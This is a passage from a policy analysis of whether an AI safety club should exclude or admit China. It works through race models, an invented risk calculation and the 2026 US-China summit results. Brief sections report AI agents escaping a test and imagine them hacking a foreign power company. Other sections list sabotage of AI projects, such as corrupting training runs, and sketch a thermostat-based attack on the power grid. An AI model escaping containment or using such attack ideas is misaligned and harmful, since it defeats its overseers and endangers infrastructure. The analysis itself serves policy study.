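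Fewer teams usually mean less risk, but removing one of many makes little difference. When µ = 1, enmity is at its maximum and the teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 86 percent with six teams and 83 percent with five. Even if denial took China out of the race completely, American companies would still be racing each other.

### A lead can also provoke the follower

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the race over many periods. Each of two states has a level of technical knowledge, from 1 to 3, that rises by chance over time. In each period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more capable than its knowledge allows.

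A more capable version is more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster for both sides. The risk is δ0 if a state deploys the strongest version it can build, and a smaller δ1 if it deploys the next one down. At level 3, it can deploy without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Here too, e measures enmity. It is always less than 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

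Suppose both states are at level 2. If they wait, each has an even chance of eventually losing, so its expected loss is e ÷ 2. Deploying the weaker version ends the race in a given period with probability p but carries a δ1 chance of disaster, so the gamble is worth taking if p × e is greater than 2 × δ1. A laggard at level 1 would be deploying the strongest version it can build, which carries the higher risk δ0, so it needs a stronger reason to gamble.

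Within certain ranges of the other values, the product p × e decides which situation is most dangerous:

- If the product is low, both states wait until the technology is safe.
- If it is moderate, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up.
- If it is high, the laggard gambles immediately, and the race becomes safer when it catches up, because it can then deploy an equally capable version that it understands better.

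For example, suppose δ1 is 1 percent and the weaker version has a one-in-eight chance of ending the race in each period. Both states then wait if enmity is 0.16 or less.

The most dangerous follower is therefore a hostile state that is behind but could still win. A state much further behind gives up. China seems closer to the first case, since its developers are only months behind and have enough chips for some very large training runs. If so, the present level of denial could leave China in the most dangerous position, where it cannot win safely but might win by taking risks.

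This could justify helping China catch up or pushing it much further behind. Stafford and colleagues discuss both possibilities for a hypothetical US-China race in autonomous weapons, but warn against drawing such a general lesson. They think reducing enmity may work better. In their model, greater enmity never lowers the risk of disaster.

The result also depends on the laggard being able to win outright with inferior technology, as might be possible with a cyberweapon. But if an AI system that is nine months out of date can't bring a decisive win, China would have little to gain from deploying it recklessly, and denial would be less provocative than the model predicts.

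In the same model, sharing safety research can backfire. With enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, both states hold back if deploying their strongest version carries a risk above about 20 percent, but both deploy it if the risk is below about 17 percent. A discovery that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This problem is smaller when enmity is high, because hostile states would deploy the risky version anyway. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety measures also advance capabilities, so sharing them may spread what a club wants to contain.

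*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents the formal model closest to an inclusive club. In it, the laggard gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of leading are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between them is moderate. The United States could therefore wait too long if it delayed bargaining until its lead was as large as possible.

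### When would both sides hold back?

The usual case for racing to AGI treats the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, a state scores 4 for racing alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back while its rival races, so racing scores higher whatever the rival does. The paper then lowers the score for a joint race from 2 to 1, because such a race raises many risks at once, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get the complete dominance it hopes for. With these scores, a state that expects its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing, but one that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too.

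*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but its AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The model sets the value of a safe win at 1 and measures the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

The table applies the model's formulas to a winner-take-all race with a moderately uncertain outcome. In the right-hand column, one state has a lead of 0.2 and would win 73 percent of the time if both states did the same thing.

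| Cost of a catastrophe | States are level | One state leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 2 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 3 | Both pause | Both pause |

If the model sets the harm from a catastrophe at 1, the lead makes the leader careful, but the follower takes the chance to overtake it. If the harm is 2, the same lead helps, because the leader pauses whatever the follower does and the follower is too afraid of a catastrophe to take advantage. The effect of an American lead would therefore depend on how bad China's leaders think a catastrophe would be. Shared evidence about dangerous incidents could change their minds, and a club that included China would have more of it to share. The model has only one round, though, so neither state can catch the other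 cheating and respond.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models a race between two players, but it treats them as equals who learn about safety at the same rate, so it is little help in deciding how large a lead is safest.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI companies that may be unequal and can keep responding to each other. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can change its speed at any time, from 0 to a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster may end both companies' profits.

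The outcome depends on two thresholds. Let λ be the constant rate at which racing causes disaster. Let α be how fast a company's own progress raises its profits, and β how fast a rival's progress lowers them.

- If λ is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the companies can't sustain permanent restraint.
- If λ is above (1 − g) × α, restraint is stable, but a race in which both always go at full speed is not.
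- Between the two, either can last, depending on what each company expects of the other.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so companies can sustain restraint at much lower levels of danger.

In one example between the thresholds, a leader whose rival keeps racing throughout gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down, so it races. The difference is small, and an agreement could be enough to change what each side expects. But a leader that slows down in this model loses its lead, which a club against China exists to prevent. The follower keeps racing until it catches up, and the two advance together only after that.

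Openness also helps sustain restraint in this game, the opposite of its effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If companies can hide new capabilities for long enough, one that cheats can gain a large lead before its rival responds, and restraint can break down at intermediate levels of danger. A club that lasted for years would be more like this game than a single-move race, so inspections would probably do more good than harm.

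### A calculation with invented numbers

None of these models compares the two clubs directly. The following example uses invented numbers to show which assumptions matter, and it treats the risks from American and Chinese developers as independent.

| | Excluding China | Admitting China |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from the leader | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that China reaches dangerous capability | 50% | 80% |
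| China's risk if it gets there | 10% | 3% if it complies, 10% if it does not |

If the club excludes China, the Chinese risk is 50 percent of 10 percent, or 5 percent. The chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent, so the risk of at least one is 9.75 percent.

If the club admits China and China is certain to comply, the Chinese risk is 80 percent of 3 percent, or 2.4 percent, and the total is about 7.3 percent. If China is certain to cheat, the Chinese risk is 8 percent and the total is 12.6 percent. Each percentage point added to the chance of compliance lowers the Chinese risk by 0.056 points. Admission therefore matches exclusion when the chance of compliance is about 54 percent, which is enough to lower the Chinese risk from 8 percent to 5 percent.

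| Change to the assumptions | Admission is safer if the chance of compliance is above |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Exclusion raises the leader's risk to 7% | 18% |
| Admission adds a 2% risk of hostile use by a stronger China | 88% |
| Both of these | 52% |
| Denial leaves China a 70% chance of reaching dangerous capability | 18% |
| Denial leaves China a 30% chance | 89% |

Exclusion might raise the leader's risk if hostility made American developers hurry. If their lead made them more careful instead, their risk would fall and the threshold would rise. The 2 percent risk of hostile use represents the danger that China would use its extra computing power for war or coercion.

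The comparison also depends on the time period. If denial only delayed China, then over a long enough period its chance of reaching dangerous capability would be 80 percent under either design. Any chance of compliance would then make admission safer, unless admission added other risks. But a delay could be valuable if safety research advanced in the meantime and made even a careless Chinese developer less dangerous. If denial cut China's chance of reaching dangerous capability below 24 percent, exclusion would be safer than admission even with perfect compliance.

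The two risks may not be independent. If American and Chinese developers used the same flawed training method, they might cause a disaster in the same circumstances, so China's carelessness would add less to the total risk.

It is hard to say whether the chance of compliance is above 54 percent. Z.ai's lack of a safety framework is a bad sign, though a club that rewarded compliance might get more of it.

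### Loss of control

The best argument for exclusion is that promises about conduct inside a laboratory are hard to check, while denying China chips works without its cooperation. Fewer chips mean fewer chances for a careless developer to build a system it cannot control. An exclusive club could also leave fewer competing developers among its own members. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States and its allies eventually train frontier models together at highly secure facilities. He thinks this could be safer than leaving the training to rival companies or a single country.

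Supporters of admission reply that racing undermines the safety research it is supposed to protect. *Against racing to AGI* points out that much of this research consists of tests to determine when developers should stop, which are of little use to a developer that feels unable to stop. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one.

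Fear of a rival could make governments accept very high risks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. They think officials in an AI race might tolerate a more than 10 percent chance of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

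Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would work. Armed forces want some of the capabilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Supporters of exclusion can fairly say that a Chinese signature would not reassure American developers enough for them to slow down.

The main dispute is over how much membership would change what Chinese developers do when nobody is watching. In the invented example, full compliance cuts their risk from 10 to 3 percent. If it cut the risk only to 7 percent, the Chinese risk inside the club would be at least 5.6 percent, and exclusion would be safer even if compliance were certain. Admission is therefore safer only if the rules make a large difference inside the laboratory, where compliance is hardest to check.

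### Misuse by third parties

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues use this case to argue that AI could make such groups much more dangerous by guiding them through work that used to require experts. A similar group could attack a power grid by making digital thermostats switch on and off together until the surges burned out transformers, which can take years to replace.

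A lead gives defenders time to prepare before an equally capable Chinese model becomes available to everyone. Exclusion also keeps chips under closer control, so fewer might reach terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium.

Defenders may need more time than any likely lead would give them. A web browser can be patched within days, but the software in water plants and power stations can go unpatched for years, sometimes because its maker has gone out of business. Even the 24-month lead at the top of Anthropic's range would leave many of these systems exposed. Many viruses also have no cure. Once a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model that can help with cyber or biological attacks, denial no longer provides protection anywhere.

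An inclusive club could instead require members to keep these weights private as a condition of entry. Outsiders could check this rule more easily than most, because publication is visible. China would also benefit, because terrorists could use a Chinese model against China. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the great powers' common interest in preventing such misuse to their interest in keeping nuclear material from terrorists.

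Supporters of exclusion reasonably reply that chips supplied to China as a reward would help its companies build dangerous models sooner, and that expelling China after a breach would not undo it. That strengthens the case for offering market access before chips.

The better design depends on whether a lead over China would last long enough for defenders to prepare. Six months may be enough for software that gets frequent updates. It probably isn't for infrastructure and biology, so admitting China is better there if it will accept a rule on model weights. If it refuses, a club against China is better because it still gives defenders a short delay.

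### The fear of preventive attack

A club against China might provoke the war it is meant to deter. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government that sees a rival close to superintelligence has a reason to disable the rival's project before it succeeds. The rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone may die if it loses control.

They describe a ladder of possible actions:

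1. Spying on the developer's staff and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the model turns out badly.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missile strikes on the same targets.
5. Wider attacks, or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which rival states can sabotage each other's AI projects. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argues that it already exists because sabotage is fairly easy and data centres are hard to protect. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long, and insiders or hackers could still damage it. If both governments understand this, neither should risk a bid for dominance.

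A large lead makes the problem worse if it looks decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems take over AI research and speed it up tenfold. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace, and Beijing might see little point in waiting. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war.

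The same paper identifies a dilemma for any race strategy. China might not attack if it thought it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. A lead long enough to leave time for safety might frighten China into attacking.

History only partly supports this argument. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists sabotage that governments did carry out against the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. But Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea's arsenal was far smaller than America's. Covert sabotage of an American project seems much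 more likely than missile strikes, though it could still escalate.

Beijing might also doubt that an American lead would be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* argues that dominance may require a lead of many generations of models, since armed forces still need large numbers of weapons and factories take time to produce them. If China's leaders believed this, they would have less reason to strike first. Advocates of exclusion who say that a lead of two or three years would decide the balance of power strengthen China's case for a preventive attack.

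The best argument for exclusion here is that China's armed forces could use the chips it received. A stronger China might be more willing to start a war and harder to deter. AI could also make nuclear deterrence less stable by helping one side find the other's submarines and mobile missile launchers, so helping a rival develop such systems would be a serious risk.

Supporters of admission reply that denial doesn't remove these dangers, since China already has nuclear weapons and capable AI. They would add that rivals need ways to avoid mistakes. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and disrupt them. Without inspections, a Chinese intelligence service might mistake a large data centre that serves ordinary customers for a secret superintelligence project. *Against racing to AGI* adds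 that such standoffs are probably temporary, because more efficient training will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for dangerous work.

The answer depends mainly on how much each policy changes the chance of war. If, in the invented example, excluding China added a 2 percent chance of preventive war and admitting it added a 2 percent chance of hostile use, the two risks would cancel out and the threshold for compliance would return to 54 percent. If the risk of hostile use were zero instead, the threshold would be about 20 percent.

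Governments can reduce the fear of attack without giving China any chips. Hendrycks and colleagues favour stricter enforcement against chip smuggling, including to China, but also want rivals to inspect each other's most worrying AI projects and agree on how to respond to them. Inspections would address Beijing's fear of an American breakthrough, while the chip controls would limit what China could do with a breakthrough of its own. This policy would be harder to combine with an open campaign to keep China permanently behind, because Chinese inspectors would be measuring a lead that Washington had promised to keep.

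## What would Washington and Beijing accept?

As of 5 December 2026, the United States and China would accept a hotline for warning each other about AI incidents and little else that is specific. They have agreed to set up the hotline and to hold regular talks about AI, but neither has agreed to a rule that would restrict its own developers. President Trump rejects global AI rules, and that position would rule out most versions of either club. Beijing objects to measures that would stop it from catching up.

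### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The leaders discussed the idea in May but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

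The first round took place in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (杨, 2026), a report from Chinese state radio, places it within the two countries' trade consultations. This was a change from the Biden administration's AI talks with China. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led those talks for the United States, while China treated them, like its climate talks, as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations.

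Analysts at Fudan University think the trade teams took over the talks because they already met often and had a stable channel. They expected the talks to turn towards export controls as a result. That could help an inclusive club, since trade officials can offer market access in return for safety rules. But these officials may also treat safety as one more item to trade against goods such as soybeans and coal.

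Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of results. He and Trump met again for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. A month earlier, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) had reported that officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of that meeting.

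### What each side has confirmed

| Term | Announced | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | September | Both governments |
| Another round of talks by the end of November | September | Both governments |
| A channel for AI incidents | September | Both governments |
| Faster work on military crisis communications | September | Both governments |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | September | The White House |
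| An action plan for "strategic stability" | November | China's official account |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | November | Trump |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

The first three terms are the firmest because they appear both in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the official Chinese list of eight results, and in the White House fact sheet that Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two militaries are to sign a memorandum on preventing crises, though China's statement gave few details.

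The White House also announced that both countries would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese list still uses the ordinary term, and Xinhua's Shenzhen report used "super intelligence" only when describing what Trump said. The new name could mislead readers. The "SI Dialogue" is about AI in general, and its creation doesn't mean the two governments are negotiating a halt to superintelligence.

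### "Minimum guardrails"

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump. He told NBC after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi both thought at least minimum guardrails would be good but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). An agency report in Emarat Al Youm's *ترامب* (2026) also gives Trump as the source for the agreement.

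*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the official Chinese account published by Xinhua, contains no such agreement. In it, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate better on preventing AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, and Trump proposed more cooperation in several fields, including farm products, energy and super intelligence.

The two accounts are compatible, but they describe a shared interest rather than a rule. A "guardrail" could be a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, a duty to test models for biological risks, or a promise to keep talking, so no one could say today whether a Chinese or American company had broken it.

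### Humans in military decisions

The evidence for the military understanding is slightly better, because a senior official described it on the record. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But China's account of the meeting mentions only human control of AI in general. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

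Bessent also described it in two ways. At first he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Later he said that no major military operation should be launched without a human. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, that would satisfy the second version, because a human launched the operation, but it would probably break the first.

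Even the stricter version would be hard to check. An officer who approves 200 targets in a minute is involved in the decision, and a foreign government could not tell how carefully the officer had reviewed them.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi set a firmer precedent by agreeing that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments announced the agreement. If Beijing published the Shenzhen understanding in similar terms, it would be much easier to believe that both sides meant the same thing.

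### How the incident channel might work

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each government would tell the other.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism would need named contacts on both sides, an agreed way to classify incidents, and procedures for emergencies. He thinks it could become the first between the US and China designed for AI crises. He argues that the two governments would only need to recognise that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other.

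For example, suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers would see an attack from American servers, and Beijing might assume that Washington had ordered it. If there were a working channel between the two governments, an American official could call within the hour, explain that it was an accident and help the Chinese engineers shut the agents out.

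The call depends on the American official knowing what happened, and the company would usually know first. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, says the plan has a gap because it leaves out private companies. American law does little to fill that gap. Even the states that require incident reports give companies at least three days to file them, which is far too long for a crisis like this one.

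Earlier hotlines also give reason for doubt. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Chinese officials may not want to answer a call before their leaders have decided what to say.

The channel would do more to prevent a war caused by misunderstanding than to prevent misuse or loss of control, because it would not require any developer to change its practices.

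### Washington's terms

Trump objects mainly to rules that could slow American companies down. On the day he received Xi at the White House, he wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he went further and opposed global regulation of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) attributes his opposition to a fear of hampering innovation.

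*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these statements with the talks his own officials were holding. The two are fairly easy to reconcile, because a hotline puts no burden on American developers, while a global rule might require them to hold back a model.

This position is as much a problem for an exclusive club as for an inclusive one. Amodei's coalition of democracies would also regulate its own members' developers. Trump might like the part of that plan that keeps chips from China, but a group that did only that would have no safety conditions, so it would not be an AI safety club.

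His administration has kept tightening the chip limits while it talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. Afterwards, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and said that the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition.

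A broader deal is also harder because Washington would be offering access to American models to companies it believes are already copying them. On 8 September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing called the charge groundless.

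### Pressure from Congress

Congress could limit what any president can offer China. The executive branch mostly controls export licences, so Trump could allow H200 sales by announcing them. But if Congress wrote the chip limits into law, a president could not lift them to reward China for good conduct.

Members of Congress have tried to do this. In 2025 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer scarce AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Negotiators dropped it from the final law. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, as it can with arms sales.

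Both bills had supporters in both parties, so the Republican losses in November's midterm elections probably won't ease the pressure. A spying scandal has added to it. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Nvidia's chief executive resigned shortly before the summit over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. A politician who proposed selling China better Nvidia chips in return for safety promises would have a hard time this winter.

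Laws of this kind would suit an exclusive club, because a ban passed by Congress would be harder to trade away for soybean purchases. They would weaken an inclusive club, because China would have less reason to comply if its reward depended on a vote in Congress.

### Beijing's terms

China set out its general position in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their political system. It supported talks within the United Nations on creating an international AI institution, and opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development. It also opposed unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, chiefly a reference to American export controls. Chinese officials regularly accuse Washington of stretching the idea of national security to justify them.

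A club that admitted only democracies would violate almost all of this, but an inclusive club could satisfy most of it if China helped write the rules.

Xi's statements in 2026 follow the same pattern. *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026) reports that he said at the White House that the two countries could compete but should cooperate more, and that each should develop its strengths instead of guarding against the other. He offered to continue the AI dialogue and to work together against misuse. The Business Times saw some openness to setting boundaries in his remarks. That may be right, but "human control" is an easy principle to support when there is no test for whether a country has met it.

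How the two governments describe their wider relationship gives a better idea of what Beijing wants. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two leaders agreed in May to build their relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments had put "respect" before those two words. Diao Daming, a professor at Renmin University, said on Chinese state radio that respect means accepting each other's social system and path of development, and that reciprocity means one side cannot have all the rights while the other has all the duties.

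By that standard, Beijing would refuse an entry condition about civil liberties or independent courts. It could accept a rule that made OpenAI and DeepSeek put their models through the same biological weapons test before release, but it would object if American officials graded the results for both companies.

### Would Beijing accept inspectors?

Beijing has not publicly offered to let foreigners inspect its AI laboratories or data centres, and none of the eight results in Xinhua's September list concerns inspection. But China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors visit its declared sites under the same rules that apply to the United States.

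That precedent suggests that the inspectors would have to work for an international body, that American sites would have to be open to them too, and that China would need a say in running that body. Even then, both governments would have secrets to protect, and Beijing would be especially reluctant to open Huawei's factories.

Bessent suggested an easier step in a speech in New York before the Shenzhen summit. He said he hoped the two countries would exchange norms for testing large models and build a channel for reporting risks, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). Each government could then test its own companies using methods the other understood. China's account of Shenzhen does not mention exchanging norms, but doing so would fit Beijing's terms because neither side would inspect the other. It could also lead to the mutual recognition of test results that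 Zhou Bowen has urged.

### Would Beijing join an American-led body?

Beijing would probably not accept a club in which the United States set the rules and China followed them, which is close to what Lehane offered in May. China wants equal rights and a central role for the United Nations, where it has a veto in the Security Council.

A body that the two countries led together would stand a better chance. Diao described the new dialogue as giving global AI governance a "dual engine" of the United States and China. That fits poorly with Beijing's talk of equality for all countries, large and small, but it resembles the joint council in the superintelligence agreement. Chinese officials might well accept a leading role in private while publicly asking for a UN label.

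The club's name and seat could matter more than its technical work. China might sign testing rules under UN auspices that it would reject from an American agency, even if the text were identical. The club's founders could accept UN auspices without giving up much, since this would not change what any laboratory had to do.

### Would it demand chips?

Beijing apparently would not demand relief from chip controls in exchange for a hotline. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules on 16 November, and three days later Xi still met Trump, called for more coordination on AI safety, and agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. The tighter rules would have given Beijing a good excuse to cancel if it had made relief a condition of talking about AI at all.

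Beijing would be giving something up if it joined a club that restricted Chinese developers, and chips are an obvious thing to ask for in return. But it may value American chips less than it used to. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 because China was building up its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was many years behind. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators in China say further curbs will only speed up self-sufficiency. Some of this is surely bravado, given how many chips smugglers have brought in. Still, an offer of older Nvidia chips might not persuade Beijing to accept many restrictions, and Washington is refusing to sell the newer ones.

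Washington may also use chip concessions to bargain for rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. China restricted exports of them in 2025, and the White House is still trying to get shipments back to what it calls appropriate levels. Lutnick linked the earlier sale of Nvidia chips to these materials. If Washington trades its chip concessions for minerals, it will have fewer left to offer for safety rules.

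### Experts who want more, or less

Several American experts disagree with Trump about how fast AI should advance. Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for a slowdown to improve safety, though Lim and Kok note that he also described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world. So he opposes Trump on domestic regulation but largely agrees with him on chips. Parrack and the American Enterprise Institute have also argued that the United States could slow down and stay ahead.

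Others expect little from diplomacy. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged and that future talks would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. Events since then have mostly supported this conclusion. George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, is less pessimistic. He thinks China sees America's "zero sum" attitude as the main obstacle, but he thinks the two countries can still cooperate on a few common interests and leave harder subjects, such as distillation and AI weapons, for later meetings.

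Some Chinese experts have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, joined Western scientists in calling for research into how states could verify each other's claims about AI safety. They also wanted developers of models above a set capability threshold to make a strong case that the models were safe before deploying them. Z.ai's chief executive later signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, but Beijing has rejected American calls to slow down.

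These people show that some in China support stricter rules, but not how much influence they have. Chinese scholars rarely contradict their leaders in public, so more of them may disagree than outsiders can see, whether they want stricter rules or looser ones.

### From agreed to refused

The table ranks possible terms by how likely both governments are to accept them. The first row is settled, and the other rankings are judgments based on what each government has said and done.

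| Term | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| A human must launch any major military operation | Says both agreed | Likely, given Xi's statements |
| Exchange of testing methods | Proposed it | Possible |
| Defined minimum guardrails | Possible, if they don't slow companies down | Likely, if they apply equally |
| No publication of dangerous model weights | Possible | Reluctant |
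| Inspection of data centres by an international body | Reluctant | Reluctant |
| A body with authority over Chinese developers, led by Washington | Possible, if it spares American companies | Likely to refuse |
| Advanced chips in return for safety rules | Refuses for now | Would welcome the chips |
| Binding global rules | Refuses | Supports UN talks |
| A halt to more capable models | Refuses | Refuses |

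Exchanging testing methods looks like the best next step. It needs no chips, no inspectors and no vote in Congress, and it would give officials in both countries some practice judging each other's evidence.

The rule on model weights would do more to prevent misuse, but Beijing would give up a real advantage by accepting it. Roytburg describes China as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, and much of the appeal is that anyone can download the models. Beijing might accept a narrow version, since Z.ai has already delayed publishing one model's weights because of the model's hacking ability. If the rule covered only models above an agreed level of danger, Chinese companies could keep publishing nearly everything else.

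Neither government's refusals are fixed. Trump's chip policy has changed direction several times, and he talked of guardrails the same day he opposed global rules. A serious accident could quickly bring both leaders closer to agreement, or push them further apart if each blamed the other.

### The December meeting

In mid-December, Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf club near Miami. Trade will take up much of the agenda. The two sides still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

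A text that both governments publish is the sign of agreement on AI to look for. A joint sentence on human control of military operations, a list of incidents that would trigger a call, or a date for exchanging testing methods would each be firmer than anything Trump and Bessent brought back from Shenzhen.

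## What would other governments join?

Other governments have readily joined AI groupings that offer investment, technology or a say in the rules and require little in return, but none of these is a safety club. The two largest are Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai. A network of government testing bodies and the Paris Call, a declaration of November 2026, focus more on safety, but neither gives members a substantial benefit that depends on safety.

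| Grouping | Members | Duties | Benefits | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026, including the US | Non-binding cooperation on supply chains and sensitive technology | Investment and a promise of access to technology | No rules for AI models |
| WAICO | 37 states by early August 2026, including China | Broad cooperation | Training, technology and a seat on its council | A general aim, with no tests |
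| Safety institutes' network | Government testing bodies, including the US but not China | None for developers | Shared testing methods | Research on testing |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies, without the US or China | Outside testing "where appropriate" and incident alerts | Other signatories' alerts | Direct, but with no common limit on risk |

### Pax Silica

Seven countries founded Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by ITIF, an American technology think tank. The new signatories included India, the European Union, two Gulf states and several Latin American countries.

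The founding declaration of Pax Silica, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces in full, covers everything from minerals and energy to frontier models. Its members promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to all of this technology and agree to coordinate how they protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". They call trustworthy AI systems essential but do not commit to testing models or regulating developers.

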